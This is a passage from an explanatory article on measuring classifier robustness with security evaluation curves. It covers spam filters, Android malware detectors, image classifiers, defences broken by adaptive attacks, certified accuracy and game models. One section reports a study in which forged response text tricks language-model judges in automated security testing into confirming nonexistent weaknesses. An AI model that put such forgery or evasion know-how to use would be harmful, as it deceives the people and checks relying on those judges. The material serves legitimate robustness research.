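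When the attack has no budget limit, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends the mean or median distance to a successful attack as the most useful single number. It also recommends extending the plot until accuracy reaches zero. Filter B's plot stops before then, and thirty of its messages need more than six changes. Because the designer doesn't know how many more, they can calculate the median but not the mean.

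The budget at which a classifier catches nothing is a poor guide by itself, because the classifier may have become useless at a much smaller budget. In *Accuracy-perturbation Curves for Evaluation of Adversarial Attack and Defence Methods*, Šircelj and Skočaj object to evaluations that look only at error rates of 100 per cent, since even 50 per cent would be a problem in practice.

The breakpoint has a different weakness because it is defined relative to each curve's own fall. A filter whose curve fell only from 90 messages to 88 would still have a breakpoint, possibly at a budget of 1. A breakpoint therefore means little unless the size of the fall is given with it.

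The last two rows of the table are areas under the curve, divided by the number of budgets. An area gives every budget the same weight, so the designer in effect assumes that spammers are equally likely to change no words, one word, and so on up to the end of the plot. The ranking can therefore depend on where the plot ends. Extending it from four words to six adds two budgets at which filter A catches nothing, which puts filter B ahead.

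### Weighting the budgets

A designer who has some idea of what attackers will spend can use that instead of equal weights. If a share $q(b)$ of malicious inputs comes from attackers with a budget of $b$, the expected detection is

$$\bar D = \sum_b q(b)\,D(b)$$

where $D(b)$ is the share caught at that budget. This is the probability that a malicious input costs more to disguise than its sender is willing to spend, if large and small spenders send similar inputs.

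With the two filters above, the ranking flips when the mix of spammers changes:

| Share of spam from spammers who may change 0, 2 and 5 words | Filter A catches | Filter B catches |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, 30%, 20% | 76.0% | 70.0% |
| 20%, 30%, 50% | 46.6% | 53.5% |

Few designers know these shares, but they can work out how large a share would change their decision. If every spammer can change either two words or five, filter B is the better choice if those who can change five send more than 46 per cent of the spam. A designer who is confident that the true figure is near 10 per cent doesn't need a better estimate. The weights should reflect how many words spammers are willing to change, which may be far more than they changed to beat an older filter. If some attacks do more damage than others, the designer can weight them by damage as well as by number.

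### Rankings that changed with the test

In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Dong, Fu and colleagues tested 16 image classifiers against 15 attacks. They used curves because they thought results at one budget were often not enough. Eight of the classifiers sorted small photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection into ten classes. Of these eight, PGD-AT and TRADES were the most robust against attackers with full access. Both had learned from images altered by an attack, a method called adversarial training.

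To draw the curves, the researchers used binary search to look for the smallest budget at which an attack succeeds on each image. If an attack succeeds at a budget of 0.04, the program tries 0.02, and if that fails, it tries 0.03. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023), a later benchmark by the same group, kept this method.

The curves for PGD-AT and TRADES cross at least twice. PGD-AT is more accurate on unaltered images, at 87.3 per cent against 84.9. TRADES is ahead at a budget of 0.05, which lets the attacker change every pixel by up to 5 per cent of the brightness range, but PGD-AT is ahead again at 0.15. Changes that large are likely to be visible, so the second crossing may matter only if the attacker doesn't mind people noticing them.

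The usual single figures don't show the second crossing. Against one gradient attack with full access, TRADES had both the higher median minimum perturbation needed for evasion (0.037 against 0.030) and the higher accuracy at the standard budget of 8/255, or about 0.031. The table gives accuracy at that budget for four of the classifiers. NES and NAttack use only the classifier's scores and could make up to 20,000 queries.

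| Classifier | Unaltered images | Gradient attack, full access | NES | NAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 92.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PGD-AT | 87.3% | 48.3% | 65.5% | 48.6% |
| TRADES | 84.9% | 56.8% | 66.7% | 55.8% |
| RSE, which adds random noise | 86.1% | 23.5% | 79.7% | 48.6% |

RSE is the best of the four against NES but clearly worse than both adversarially trained classifiers against the gradient attack. Dong and colleagues think RSE's random answers ruined the estimates NES relies on. NAttack had no more access than NES, yet it reduced RSE's accuracy to that of PGD-AT, so a designer couldn't count on RSE's lead even against attackers who see only scores.

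Expected accuracy can be calculated in the same way as expected detection. Suppose attackers alter a share $s$ of the images, always using the gradient attack at this budget, and leave the rest unaltered. From the first two columns, ordinary training gives the highest overall accuracy if $s$ is below about 10 per cent, PGD-AT if it is between 10 and 22 per cent, and TRADES if it is higher. These limits are rough. The conference version of the study, *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification*, lists a different network design for the ordinary classifier than for the other two, so the classifiers differed in more than their training.

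### When a longer search changes the result

The gradient attack could take up to 20 steps at each budget. Whether that is enough depends on the classifier. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found this in *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* by fixing the size of the change and varying the number of steps. They tested 42 pretrained image encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of features, and trained a simple classifier on top of each.

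After 10 attack steps, the encoder ViT-B/16 still correctly classified 60.1 per cent of the images it had got right before the attack. After 200 steps, that share fell to 8.4 per cent. Another encoder, DINO ViT-S/16, lost only 2.0 percentage points between 10 and 200 steps. Across all 42 encoders, the share still classified correctly after 10 steps had no relation to the later loss (a rank correlation of −0.006, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none).

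The short test records more than whether each image survived. Let $M$ be the true class's lead over its closest rival, and $L$ the largest drop in that lead that the gradient at the original image predicts. The first step actually lowers the lead by $D_1$, and the best attack found within $k$ steps lowers it by $D_k$. The paper defines three "margin-drop coordinates":

$$\lambda = \frac{M}{L},\qquad \kappa = \frac{L-D_1}{L},\qquad \rho_k = \frac{D_k-D_1}{L}$$

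The image survives if the remaining lead, $M-D_k$, is above zero. Divided by $L$, this is

$$\lambda+\kappa-1-\rho_k$$

Only the last coordinate, called drift, depends on the number of steps. It measures how much the search has gained since its first step.

Two images might both start with a lead of 3 and a predicted drop of 2. On the first, one step lowers the lead by 2 and nine more steps don't lower it further, so the drift is 0. On the second, one step lowers the lead by 1 and ten steps lower it by 2, so the drift is 0.5. Both images survive with a lead of 1, but the later steps were still lowering the second image's lead, so more steps are more likely to break it. In a matched group of images from one encoder, 91.7 per cent of those like the first image survived 200 steps, compared with 33.3 per cent of those like the second.

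An encoder's median drift after 10 steps had a rank correlation of 0.811 with its later loss. In a separate group of 11 encoders, the correlation was 0.882. But many of the 42 encoders are closely related, and a calculation that accounts for this gives a range of 0.42 to 0.95 for the main correlation.

Drift can help a designer who cannot run a long test on every candidate. Seventeen of the 42 encoders lost at least 20 points between 10 and 200 steps. If the designer could test only 11 encoders further, choosing those with the most drift would find 11 of these 17, while choosing those with the best short-test results would find 5, about as many as choosing at random. The designer would still need the long test to make the final choice. Drift would have been less useful for comparing hardened classifiers, since the four that Huang and colleagues tested lost nothing between 10 and 200 steps.

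### Reporting several measures together

Fujiyama and Shamim (2026), in *Forgeable Confirmation in Automated Computer Security Testing*, report an area, a breakpoint and a minimum budget for the same kind of attack. They studied software that probes other systems for security weaknesses and decides whether each probe succeeded. Someone who controls part of a system's response can trick the software into confirming a weakness that isn't there. Effort is the share of the response the attacker writes. The curve rises as more forgeries succeed, so a smaller area is better.

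They tested a fixed rule that searches the response for certain words, and eight language models acting as judges, on 147 findings that all of them had correctly declined to confirm. In a separate test, a program looked for the shortest text that would fool the rule and four of the models:

| Decision made by | Area | Breakpoint | Most forgeries that succeeded | Shortest text found (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
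| Fixed rule | 0.980 | 2% | 100% | 3 characters |
| llama3.1:8b | 0.372 | 50% | 84% | 20 characters |
| mistral:7b | 0.332 | 50% | 68% | 36 characters |
| gemma2:9b | 0.293 | 10% | 45% | Not tested |
| qwen2.5:14b | 0.090 | 60% | 22% | 61 characters |
| deepseek-coder-v2:16b | 0.000 | None | 1% | 79 characters |

The fixed rule is the easiest to fool by every measure, but the ranking of the models depends on the measure used. Gemma2 is safer than llama3.1 by area, although it reaches its breakpoint at a much lower budget. The published figures imply that the two curves cross. When the attacker writes a tenth of the response, at least 22 per cent of forgeries succeed against gemma2 and fewer than 9 per cent against llama3.1. When the attacker can write any amount, 45 per cent succeed against gemma2 and 84 per cent against llama3.1. A designer who expects attackers to control only a small part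 of the response should therefore choose llama3.1, despite its larger area.

The minimum budget also corrects curves that overstate a classifier's security. deepseek-coder-v2 has an area of zero because the fixed list of forged texts used for the curves failed against it, but the program looking for short texts fooled it in 8 of 12 cases. llama3.1's breakpoint of 50 per cent is about 157 characters in a response of median length, but the program usually needed about 20 in the nine cases where it succeeded.

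Fujiyama and Shamim call these minimum budgets exact, but they note that each is an upper bound, because a better search might find a shorter text. The medians are also imprecise, because there are only 12 cases per model. Shamim works for the company that makes the tested software.

### Designing a flatter curve

A designer can also try to flatten the curve, which for a linear filter usually means spreading the weights more evenly. If the spammer has $n$ useful changes that together lower the score by $W$, his best $k$ changes lower it by at least $kW/n$. They lower it by exactly that amount when every change lowers the score equally, so even weights make his attack as weak as possible for a given $W$.

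In the five-message example, the spammer's four changes lowered a score by 4.8 in total, and the filter caught 5, 3, 2, 1 and 0 messages at successive budgets. Four equal changes of 1.2 have the same total:

| Changes made | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total reduction in score | 0 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Messages caught | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

The average number of changes needed to evade the classifier rises from 2.2 to 2.8. Four changes are still enough to get every message through, because evening out the weights doesn't reduce their total.

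The example assumes that unaltered messages keep their old scores, which is unlikely in practice. A word gets a large weight because it separates spam from wanted mail well, so reducing that weight can make the filter less accurate on unaltered mail.

Kolcz and Teo proposed an early method, feature weighting, in 2009. For example, a filter might record "cheap" as 0.5 instead of 1 when the word occurs. Training would then have to double the word's weight to preserve its influence, but most learning algorithms penalize large weights, so the word usually ends up with less influence. *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* classes this method as a heuristic, along with the classifier ensembles that Biggio and colleagues proposed for the same purpose.

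An ensemble combines many classifiers, each trained on a random part of the data and a random selection of the features. If a word has a weight of 3 in half of the classifiers and the other half are trained without it, its average weight is 1.5. The classifiers trained without it put more weight on other words. For linear classifiers, averaging the scores is the same as averaging the weights, so the ensemble runs as fast as a single classifier.

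The Android study compared an ensemble of 50 support vector machines with an ordinary one and with the bounded-weight version, Sec-SVM. Sec-SVM's training minimizes the usual quantity but keeps every weight between a lower and an upper limit:

$$\min_{\mathbf{w},b}\ \tfrac12\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert_2^2 + C\sum_i \max\big(0,\,1-y_i f(\mathbf{x}_i)\big)\qquad\text{subject to}\quad w^{\mathrm{lb}}\le w_k\le w^{\mathrm{ub}}$$

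The first term penalizes large weights, and the second penalizes apps that the classifier gets wrong or only narrowly right. Here $f(\mathbf{x}_i)$ is the score of app $i$, $y_i$ is 1 for malware and −1 for harmless apps, and $C$ sets the balance between the two terms.

The researchers tried nine pairs of limits and chose the one with the highest value of $A+\lambda S$, where $A$ is the detection rate without an attack, $S$ is the average detection rate over budgets from one change up to a maximum, and $\lambda$ was 0.01. This is a budget-weighted average that gives 99 per cent of the weight to zero effort and splits the remaining 1 per cent equally among the other budgets. They kept $\lambda$ small to avoid losing more ordinary detection than necessary. A designer who expected attackers to alter a tenth of all malware would set $\lambda$ at about 0.11.

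At a false positive rate of 1 per cent, the ensemble detected the most unaltered malware, over 96 per cent, and Sec-SVM detected slightly less than the ordinary classifier. The largest weight averaged 2.5 in the ordinary classifier, about 1 in the ensemble and 0.5 in Sec-SVM. An attacker with perfect knowledge reduced the ordinary classifier's detection to 60 per cent with two changes, but needed 15 to do the same to Sec-SVM. This is 7.5 times as many, rather than the paper's figure of about ten.

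The drop in detection was much larger on the newer apps that Pierazzi and colleagues used, where Sec-SVM detected 21 percentage points less unaltered malware than the ordinary classifier. If a classifier with a flatter curve loses this much but catches 40 points more of the altered malware, it is better overall only when attackers alter more than 21/(21 + 40), or about 34 per cent, of the malware they send.

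Spreading weight evenly across features also stops helping once an attacker can change enough features to make malware look almost exactly like a harmless app. No choice of weights can then separate the two, so keeping detection high at large budgets requires features that are harder to change. The Android researchers tried a version of Sec-SVM that used only features from an app's manifest, the file that lists its components and permissions, because an attacker can't easily remove those. This version detected significantly less malware than the other classifiers, even on unaltered apps.

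## Why can a curve make a classifier look safer than it is?

A successful attack proves that an input can get past a classifier at a certain cost. A failed attack proves much less, because a better one might have succeeded. Suppose input $i$ has a true minimum evasion cost of $c_i$, and an attack program gets it through at a cost of $d_i$. The program can't beat the minimum, so $d_i \ge c_i$, and for $m$ inputs and a budget of $b$,

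$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbb{I}[\,d_i > b\,]\ \ge\ \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbb{I}[\,c_i > b\,]$$

The left side is the measured curve, and the right side is the curve against the best possible attack. At each budget, the measured curve is therefore an upper bound on the classifier's performance against the best attack. The two sides are sure to be equal only when the attack is exact, like the attack that works down the list of weights in a linear spam filter.

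### Two attacks on one filter

Suppose a designer tests a nonlinear spam filter by trying two attacks on five spam messages. Attack A gets them through with 1, 1, 2, 6 and 6 changed words, and attack B with 4, 4, 3, 3 and 3. The fewest word changes that would work, which the designer doesn't know, are 1, 1, 1, 2 and 3.

| Messages caught at a budget of | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
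| Attack A | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Attack B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lower of the two curves | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Better attack for each message | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best possible attack | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Taking the lower curve at each budget gives a better estimate than either attack alone, and choosing the better attack for each message gives a better one still. At a budget of 3, the classifier catches two messages under each attack, but not the same two, so an attacker who can use both attacks gets every message through. Even this combined curve is too high at budgets of 1 and 2.

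Sheatsley and colleagues judged attacks against the lower envelope of many curves, because no single attack was the best at every budget. On handwritten digits, two well-known attacks cut accuracy steeply with almost no budget but never brought it below 1 per cent. Ranking attacks by the budget needed to reach 1 per cent would have put both last.

### How a defence can block the search

Gradient descent needs a slope to follow, and a defence can remove the slope while leaving the weakness where it was.

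Suppose a classifier gives an input a score of $3.2 - x$, where $x$ is a feature that the attacker can raise from zero, and passes the input when the score is below zero. The attacker only needs to raise $x$ to just above 3.2. If the designer rounds the score to the nearest whole number, it stays at 3 until $x$ reaches 0.7, so the slope at the starting point is zero and gradient descent never changes $x$. But raising $x$ to just above 3.7 still gets the input through. Rounding has increased the change needed for evasion by 0.5, while a curve measured by gradient descent would show the input never evading the classifier, however large a change is allowed.

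Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found several ways in which defences obscure the gradient, sometimes by accident. Some include an operation like rounding, which has no useful gradient. Others alter each image at random before classifying it, so the gradient for one random version is a poor guide to the next. Others put the image through many processing steps, which can shrink the gradient almost to nothing. For example, 40 steps that each halve the gradient would leave about a trillionth of it.

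An attacker can get around all of these. He can deal with rounding by working out the direction of each step from a smooth substitute, such as the unrounded score, and checking the result on the real classifier. He can deal with randomness by averaging the gradient over many random versions of the image. If the image goes through a long series of processing steps, he can search only among images that the processing leaves unchanged, so he doesn't need its gradient.

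### Defences that failed a second test

Athalye and colleagues tried these methods on nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference. All nine had been presented as able to withstand attackers with full access, but none came with a mathematical proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially. The claims for the other two, which both used adversarial training, held up.

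By 2020, nearly all papers on new defences included a test against an adaptive attacker, one who chooses the attack after learning how the defence works. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, examined thirteen such defences from leading conferences and circumvented every one, although some kept part of their accuracy. The table shows some of the results from both studies:

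| Defence | Year of new test | Accuracy first reported | Accuracy after the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 2018 | 80% | 30% |
| PixelDefend, which cleans up images before classifying them | 2018 | 46% | 9% |
| Random resizing and padding of images | 2018 | 32.8% | 0% |
| k-Winners-Take-All, which keeps only the strongest signals in each layer | 2020 | 50.0% | 0.16% |
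| Error-correcting codes spread over several networks | 2020 | 57% | under 5% |
| Group of networks trained to differ from one another | 2020 | 48.4% | 0% |
| Mixup inference, which blends each image with others | 2020 | about 57% | 43.9% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training | 2020 | 55% | 37% |

Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel's brightness with a row of digits, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A network that combined it with adversarial training did worse than one that used adversarial training alone, which kept about 50 per cent accuracy at the same budget. The designers had trained the combined network with a weak attack, so it had not learned to resist a stronger one.

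Mixup inference raised accuracy under attack by only about 1.4 points, from 42.5 per cent for the underlying network, instead of the reported gain of roughly 14 points. Most of the original evaluation used attackers who didn't know about the defence. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues had similarly tested their adjusted spam filter in 2004 against a spammer unaware of the adjustment.

Some failures needed no new idea. The designers of the group of differing networks had attacked it with ten steps of gradient descent. Tramèr and colleagues improved the search a little at a time:

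| Change to the attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| Original attack | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three runs for each image | 7% |
| A different type of attack on the images that remained | 5% |
| Several runs of that attack | 0% |

The other attack started from a heavily altered image that the networks already misclassified and moved back towards the original along the boundary between right and wrong answers.

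All thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues tested failed, but they had picked those defences to illustrate different ideas, so the result does not estimate how often published defences fail. They did report results for every defence they picked. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues reported that most of the language-model defences they re-evaluated also failed against attacks adapted to each defence.

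### Checks that expose a bad curve

A curve should never rise as the budget grows, because an attacker with a larger budget can also make any smaller change. If the curve does rise, the search at the larger budget has missed a successful attack. This check is useful only when the designer runs a separate attack at each budget, because a curve built from the smallest successful change to each input can't rise, even if the attack is poor.

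The curve should reach zero when the attacker's budget is unlimited. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* explains that such an attacker can always succeed, if only by turning the input into a real example of another class. If the curve stays above zero, the designer has applied the attack incorrectly.

The error-correcting codes paper plotted such a curve and misread it. Accuracy was still nearly 40 per cent when the attacker could change every pixel by half the brightness range. That budget is large enough to turn every image the same uniform grey, and a classifier must then give every image the same answer, which is right for one class in ten. The paper took the fall in the curve as evidence of robustness, but Tramèr and colleagues took the remaining 40 per cent as a sign that the attack's search had failed. They traced the failure to a series of logarithms in the code that made the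 gradient numerically unstable. After they removed the logarithms and strengthened the attack, accuracy fell below 5 per cent at a budget of 0.031 of the brightness range.

A curve can correctly level off above zero if the attacker may make only certain changes, such as adding words.

Knowing more about a classifier should never make an attacker less successful. Thermometer encoding failed this check in its designers' own results. Their attack with full access to the classifier left it 80 per cent accurate, but images altered to fool a different network left it only 67 per cent accurate.

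More search shouldn't make an attacker less successful. Athalye and colleagues list two warning signs: a single large step does better than many small ones, or random changes succeed where gradient descent fails. Tramèr and colleagues saw the second sign in a classifier of handwritten digits that combined several networks with a random element. Standard attacks had had little success, but trying a few thousand random changes on each image brought accuracy below 50 per cent. The classifier's answers varied so much that it got even unaltered images wrong 5 to 10 per cent of the time, so an attacker could submit the same image repeatedly until the classifier got it wrong.

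A designer can check whether an attack has searched enough by holding the budget fixed and plotting accuracy against the number of steps or queries. Dong and colleagues recommend this plot alongside the usual curve. If accuracy is still falling at the end of the plot, the attack needs more steps. For the group of differing networks, however, accuracy levelled off at 10 per cent after 250 steps, and it fell further only when the researchers repeated the attack and then switched to a different one.

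Researchers disagree about what a slow fall in accuracy means. Dong and colleagues consider a defence whose accuracy falls to zero after 100 attack steps more resistant than one whose accuracy falls to zero after 10. Athalye and colleagues say that a defence is no more robust because an attack takes ten seconds instead of one. The disagreement is partly about the unit of effort. If the horizontal axis shows how far the image has changed, extra computation doesn't move the true curve. Extra computation matters only when it counts towards the attacker's budget, and nine more seconds will rarely deter an attacker.

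A curve can pass all these checks and still be too high. Tramèr and colleagues thought the designers of asymmetrical adversarial training had done everything right, and at first expected the defence to survive. The defence has one detector for each class and chooses the class whose detector gives the highest score. The designers' attack raised the highest score among the wrong classes, but it could do this by raising all the scores together, which leaves the answer unchanged. The new attack picked one wrong class at a time and raised its detector's score relative to the others. Accuracy fell from 55 to 37 per cent. Further steps and restarts lowered it by only one more point, which is good evidence that a stronger attack would lower it little further, but 37 per cent is still an upper bound on the defence's accuracy under attack.

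### Combining attacks

Because different attacks succeed on different inputs, researchers often run several and count an input as safe only if all of them fail. The best-known combination for image classifiers is AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks, three of which need full access to the classifier. RobustBench, a public ranking of image classifiers, uses AutoAttack at one standard budget. This gives a single point on the curve and doesn't show how much lower that point would be with a better attack.

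Choosing attacks for such a combination is hard because researchers have tested new attacks on different models, with different measures of success and different amounts of computation, as *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) points out. AttackBench, a benchmark for attacks, gives each one the same number of queries. One query is either a forward pass through the network to get its answer or a backward pass to get a gradient. For each image, AttackBench then takes the smallest successful change that any attack in its pool found. The curve drawn from these changes is called the attack frontier.

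An attack's score is its optimality, which compares how far it and the whole pool push the curve down:

$$\text{optimality} = \frac{A_0\,\varepsilon_0 - S_a}{A_0\,\varepsilon_0 - S_{\text{pool}}}$$

$A_0$ is the ordinary accuracy, $\varepsilon_0$ is the budget at which the frontier reaches zero, and $S_a$ and $S_{\text{pool}}$ are the areas under the attack's and the pool's curves up to that budget. If ordinary accuracy is 0.9 and the frontier reaches zero at a budget of 10, the largest possible area is 9. If the area is 3 for the pool and 3.6 for the attack, the optimality is (9 − 3.6)/(9 − 3), or 90 per cent. The attack still overestimates the area by a fifth, so an attack with high optimality can have a noticeable error.

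Running every attack at full length, with random restarts and separate runs aimed at particular wrong classes, would reach the frontier but take too long. Scionis and colleagues therefore fixed the total number of queries for each image, with at most 1,000 per run, and asked how to divide them to get the highest average optimality.

There are too many possible divisions to try, so their program starts with no attacks and repeatedly makes the addition that raises optimality most per query. Suppose giving attack A another 200 queries would raise optimality by 0.4 percentage points, and giving attack B its first 100 would raise it by 0.3. The program chooses B, because B adds 0.003 points per query and A adds only 0.002. Some attacks ended up with only 100 or 200 queries because more would rarely have improved their results.

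The researchers used 30 hardened image classifiers, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs. They chose the allocations on 17 classifiers and tested them on the other 13, with 1,000 images each. In the table, L1 is the sum of the absolute changes to all pixels:

| Measure of change | Mean optimality with 4,000 queries | Mean optimality with 12,000 queries | Classifiers on which 12,000 queries matched or beat AutoAttack |
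|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 97.83% | 98.94% | 13 of 13 |
| L2 | 98.83% | 99.56% | 12 of 13 |
| L-infinity | 99.29% | 99.57% | 10 of 13 |

With 12,000 queries, the gap to the full pool was about 1.1 points for L1 and 0.4 for the other two norms. To compare whole curves, the researchers reconstructed AutoAttack's curve by running it at ten budgets. At the standard L-infinity budget alone, AutoAttack was stronger by 0.2 points on average. The largest differences were under L2. For one ImageNet classifier at the standard L2 budget, accuracy was 20.3 per cent under AutoAttack and 15.5 per cent under the new combination, so AutoAttack's figure was almost 5 points too high.

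Since more queries can only lower a curve, Scionis and colleagues suggest testing a new classifier with 4,000 queries first. If its curve is already below the curve of an established classifier tested with 12,000, the designer can reject it without further tests. This saves computation, but it doesn't prove that the established classifier is better, because that classifier's curve is also an upper bound and an attack outside the pool might lower it.

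All the attacks in the pool follow gradients, so, as Scionis and colleagues acknowledge, they can't fairly evaluate defences that obfuscate gradients. If such a defence blocks the whole pool, the frontier is too high, and a combination of those attacks can still have an optimality near 100 per cent. Tramèr and colleagues found that no single strategy would have defeated all thirteen defences they studied, and concluded that someone has to adapt the attack to each defence by hand.

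### Certified accuracy

A designer can also put a lower bound on the true curve by proving that no change to an input within a given budget alters the classifier's output. Certified accuracy at that budget is the share of inputs that the classifier gets right and for which such a proof exists. It doesn't depend on any attack, so a stronger attack can't lower it.

One kind of proof uses a limit on how steep the classifier can be. Let $M$ be the correct class's lead over its closest rival, and suppose that the lead can change by at most $K$ for each unit of straight-line distance. A change of size $\varepsilon$ then leaves a lead of at least $M-K\varepsilon$, so the answer can't change as long as

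$$\varepsilon < \frac{M}{K}$$

In an invented example, $K$ is 2 and five images have leads of 0.4, 1.0, 1.8, 2.6 and 4.0. The proof rules out successful attacks at distances below 0.2, 0.5, 0.9, 1.3 and 2.0, respectively. The best available attacks succeed at distances of 0.3, 0.8, 1.6, 1.7 and 3.1.

| L2 budget | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images with a proof | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
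| Images that survive the attacks | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

The true curve lies between the two rows. At a budget of 1, two or three images are safe, and at 1.5, between one and three are. A better attack would lower the counts in the bottom row, and a sharper proof would raise those in the top row. The gap can stay wide because $K$ describes the classifier's steepest point, and the classifier may be much flatter around a particular image.

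A certificate covers only the type of change the designer proved it for. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. If an attacker changes each by 8/255, the standard L-infinity budget, the image moves a straight-line distance of $\sqrt{3072}\times 8/255$, or about 1.74. A certificate for L2 distances up to 0.5 doesn't cover this. If the attacker can change every number, it guarantees safety only for changes of up to about 2.3/255 each. It also doesn't cover an attacker who crops the picture or shifts it sideways, if that moves the image farther than 0.5.

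## What happens when attacker and defender keep responding to each other?

A security evaluation curve describes one classifier facing one family of attacks. After deployment, the defender retrains the classifier, the attacker changes methods, and the defender retrains again. Each retrained classifier has a different curve. A new attack method can also make the unit of effort obsolete. Suppose a designer has measured effort in changed words, and spammers start putting invisible HTML comments in the middle of words such as "click". Readers see the same words, but a filter that scans the raw text no longer finds "click".

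The curves for the defences that Athalye, Tramèr and their colleagues broke were too high from the start, which is a different problem from a curve going out of date. A designer who keeps old versions of a classifier can tell the two apart by running the new attack on the version that the curve describes. If the attack succeeds there with less effort than the curve shows, using only the changes that the original test allowed, the curve was always wrong. If it does so only against the retrained version, or only with other kinds of change, the curve was right for conditions that no longer hold.

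### A game that never settled

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues simulated a sequence of responses in 2004, as an extension of their single-round game. Each round went as follows:

1. The spammer takes a naive Bayes filter trained on the current filter's verdicts as his model of that filter.
2. He goes back to his original spam and adds the words that best defeat this model.
3. The adjusted filter, which expects exactly this attack, classifies the altered mail.
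4. A new naive Bayes filter learns from the altered mail and those verdicts, and both sides start the next round from it.

On the Ling-Spam collection, a spammer who could only add words never reached an equilibrium with the filter, whose average payoff alternated between two values. An invented example shows how this can happen. A spam message scores 3, and the spammer always adds the two words that lower the score most. The filter learns only from the latest round of mail.

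| Round | Weight of "seminar" and "grammar" | Weight of "thesis" and "deadline" | Words added | New score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 each | −1 each | seminar, grammar | −1 | Passed |
| 2 | +1 each | −1 each | thesis, deadline | 1 | Blocked |
| 3 | −2 each | +1 each | seminar, grammar | −1 | Passed |
| 4 | +1 each | −1 each | thesis, deadline | 1 | Blocked |

Retraining makes the words the spammer added in the last round suspicious, because so much spam now contains them. The spammer then stops using them, and the next retraining makes them look legitimate again. A designer who drew a curve in round 2 would conclude that adding two words is not enough to evade the filter, although it was enough in round 1 and would be enough again in round 3.

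The adjusted filter did better than plain naive Bayes in every round, but the spammer was limited because he kept modelling the adjusted filter as plain naive Bayes. Dalvi and colleagues defended this simplification by showing that the two filters performed about equally well. But filters that perform equally well can still miss different messages, so a spammer who modelled the adjusted filter itself might have done better.

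The alternation also depends on training the filter on one round at a time. If it were trained on several rounds together, its training data would still include recent spam containing "seminar", so the spammer couldn't simply return to that word.

### Predicting where the responses end

Later models try to predict a stable outcome. In a Stackelberg game, one side commits to a move, and the other side sees it and replies. Kantarcıoğlu, Xi and Clifton (2010), in *Classifier evaluation and attribute selection against active adversaries*, let the attacker move first. He chooses a way $T$ of altering his inputs, and the defender then adjusts the classifier to the best rule against $T$. The attacker foresees this, so he chooses

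$$T_e=\arg\max_T \int_{L_T} r(T,\mathbf{x})\, f_T(\mathbf{x})\, d\mathbf{x}$$

Here $f_T$ is the distribution of the altered malicious inputs, $r$ is the attacker's profit from an input that gets through, and $L_T$ is the set of inputs that the adjusted classifier passes. The more the attacker alters an input, the less profit it brings. For example, malware that sends spam from an infected computer can avoid notice by sending fewer emails a day, but it earns almost nothing if it sends close to none. The defender can lower the alarm threshold to catch more of this malware, but only until the classifier flags too many ordinary computers. At some email rate and threshold between these extremes, neither side gains by changing its choice.

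The model predicts a classifier's eventual error rate, and ranking features by that rate can reverse their initial order. The next table compares three features, each used alone, with equal numbers of legitimate and malicious inputs. An unaltered malicious input earns the attacker 1 if it gets through. The starting errors follow from the published distributions.

| Feature | Gap between the average legitimate and malicious values | Profit lost per unit of change | Error at the start | Error at equilibrium |
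|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 16% | 16% |
| 2 | 2.5 | 0.45 | 11% | 13% |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 7% | 23% |

Feature 3 is the best at the start and the worst at equilibrium, because the attacker can change it without penalty. Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues also compared pairs of features, using an approximate method. The pair with the lowest initial error, 2.0 per cent, ended at 23.4 per cent. The pair with the lowest final error, 12.5 per cent, started at 7.7 per cent.

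A defender who dislikes the predicted outcome can try to change how much effort an attack takes. The online lender in the case study never verified whether applicants owned their homes, so lying about it took no effort. Checking would make the lie hard to pull off.

These predictions require each side to know the other's payoffs, the defender to stick to one type of classifier, and the attacker to look ahead. The spammer in Dalvi and colleagues' game responded only to the most recent filter, which is one reason the game could cycle.

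Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012), in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, instead have both sides choose at the same time, without seeing each other's choice. They give conditions under which the game has exactly one equilibrium, and methods for finding it. If there were two equilibria, each side might prepare for a different one. With only one, the defender can train the equilibrium classifier directly and has no reason to retrain as long as the attacker also plays the equilibrium strategy. The defender still has to know the attacker's costs.

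Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial classification: An adversarial risk analysis approach*, drop the assumption that the two sides know each other's payoffs. The defender describes the attacker's gains, costs and beliefs with probability distributions, draws 1,000 imaginary attackers from them, and works out what each would do. If 700 of them would turn the spam message $\mathbf{x}$ into the message $\mathbf{x}'$ that has just arrived, then $\mathbf{x}$ gets a weight of 0.7 in the sum

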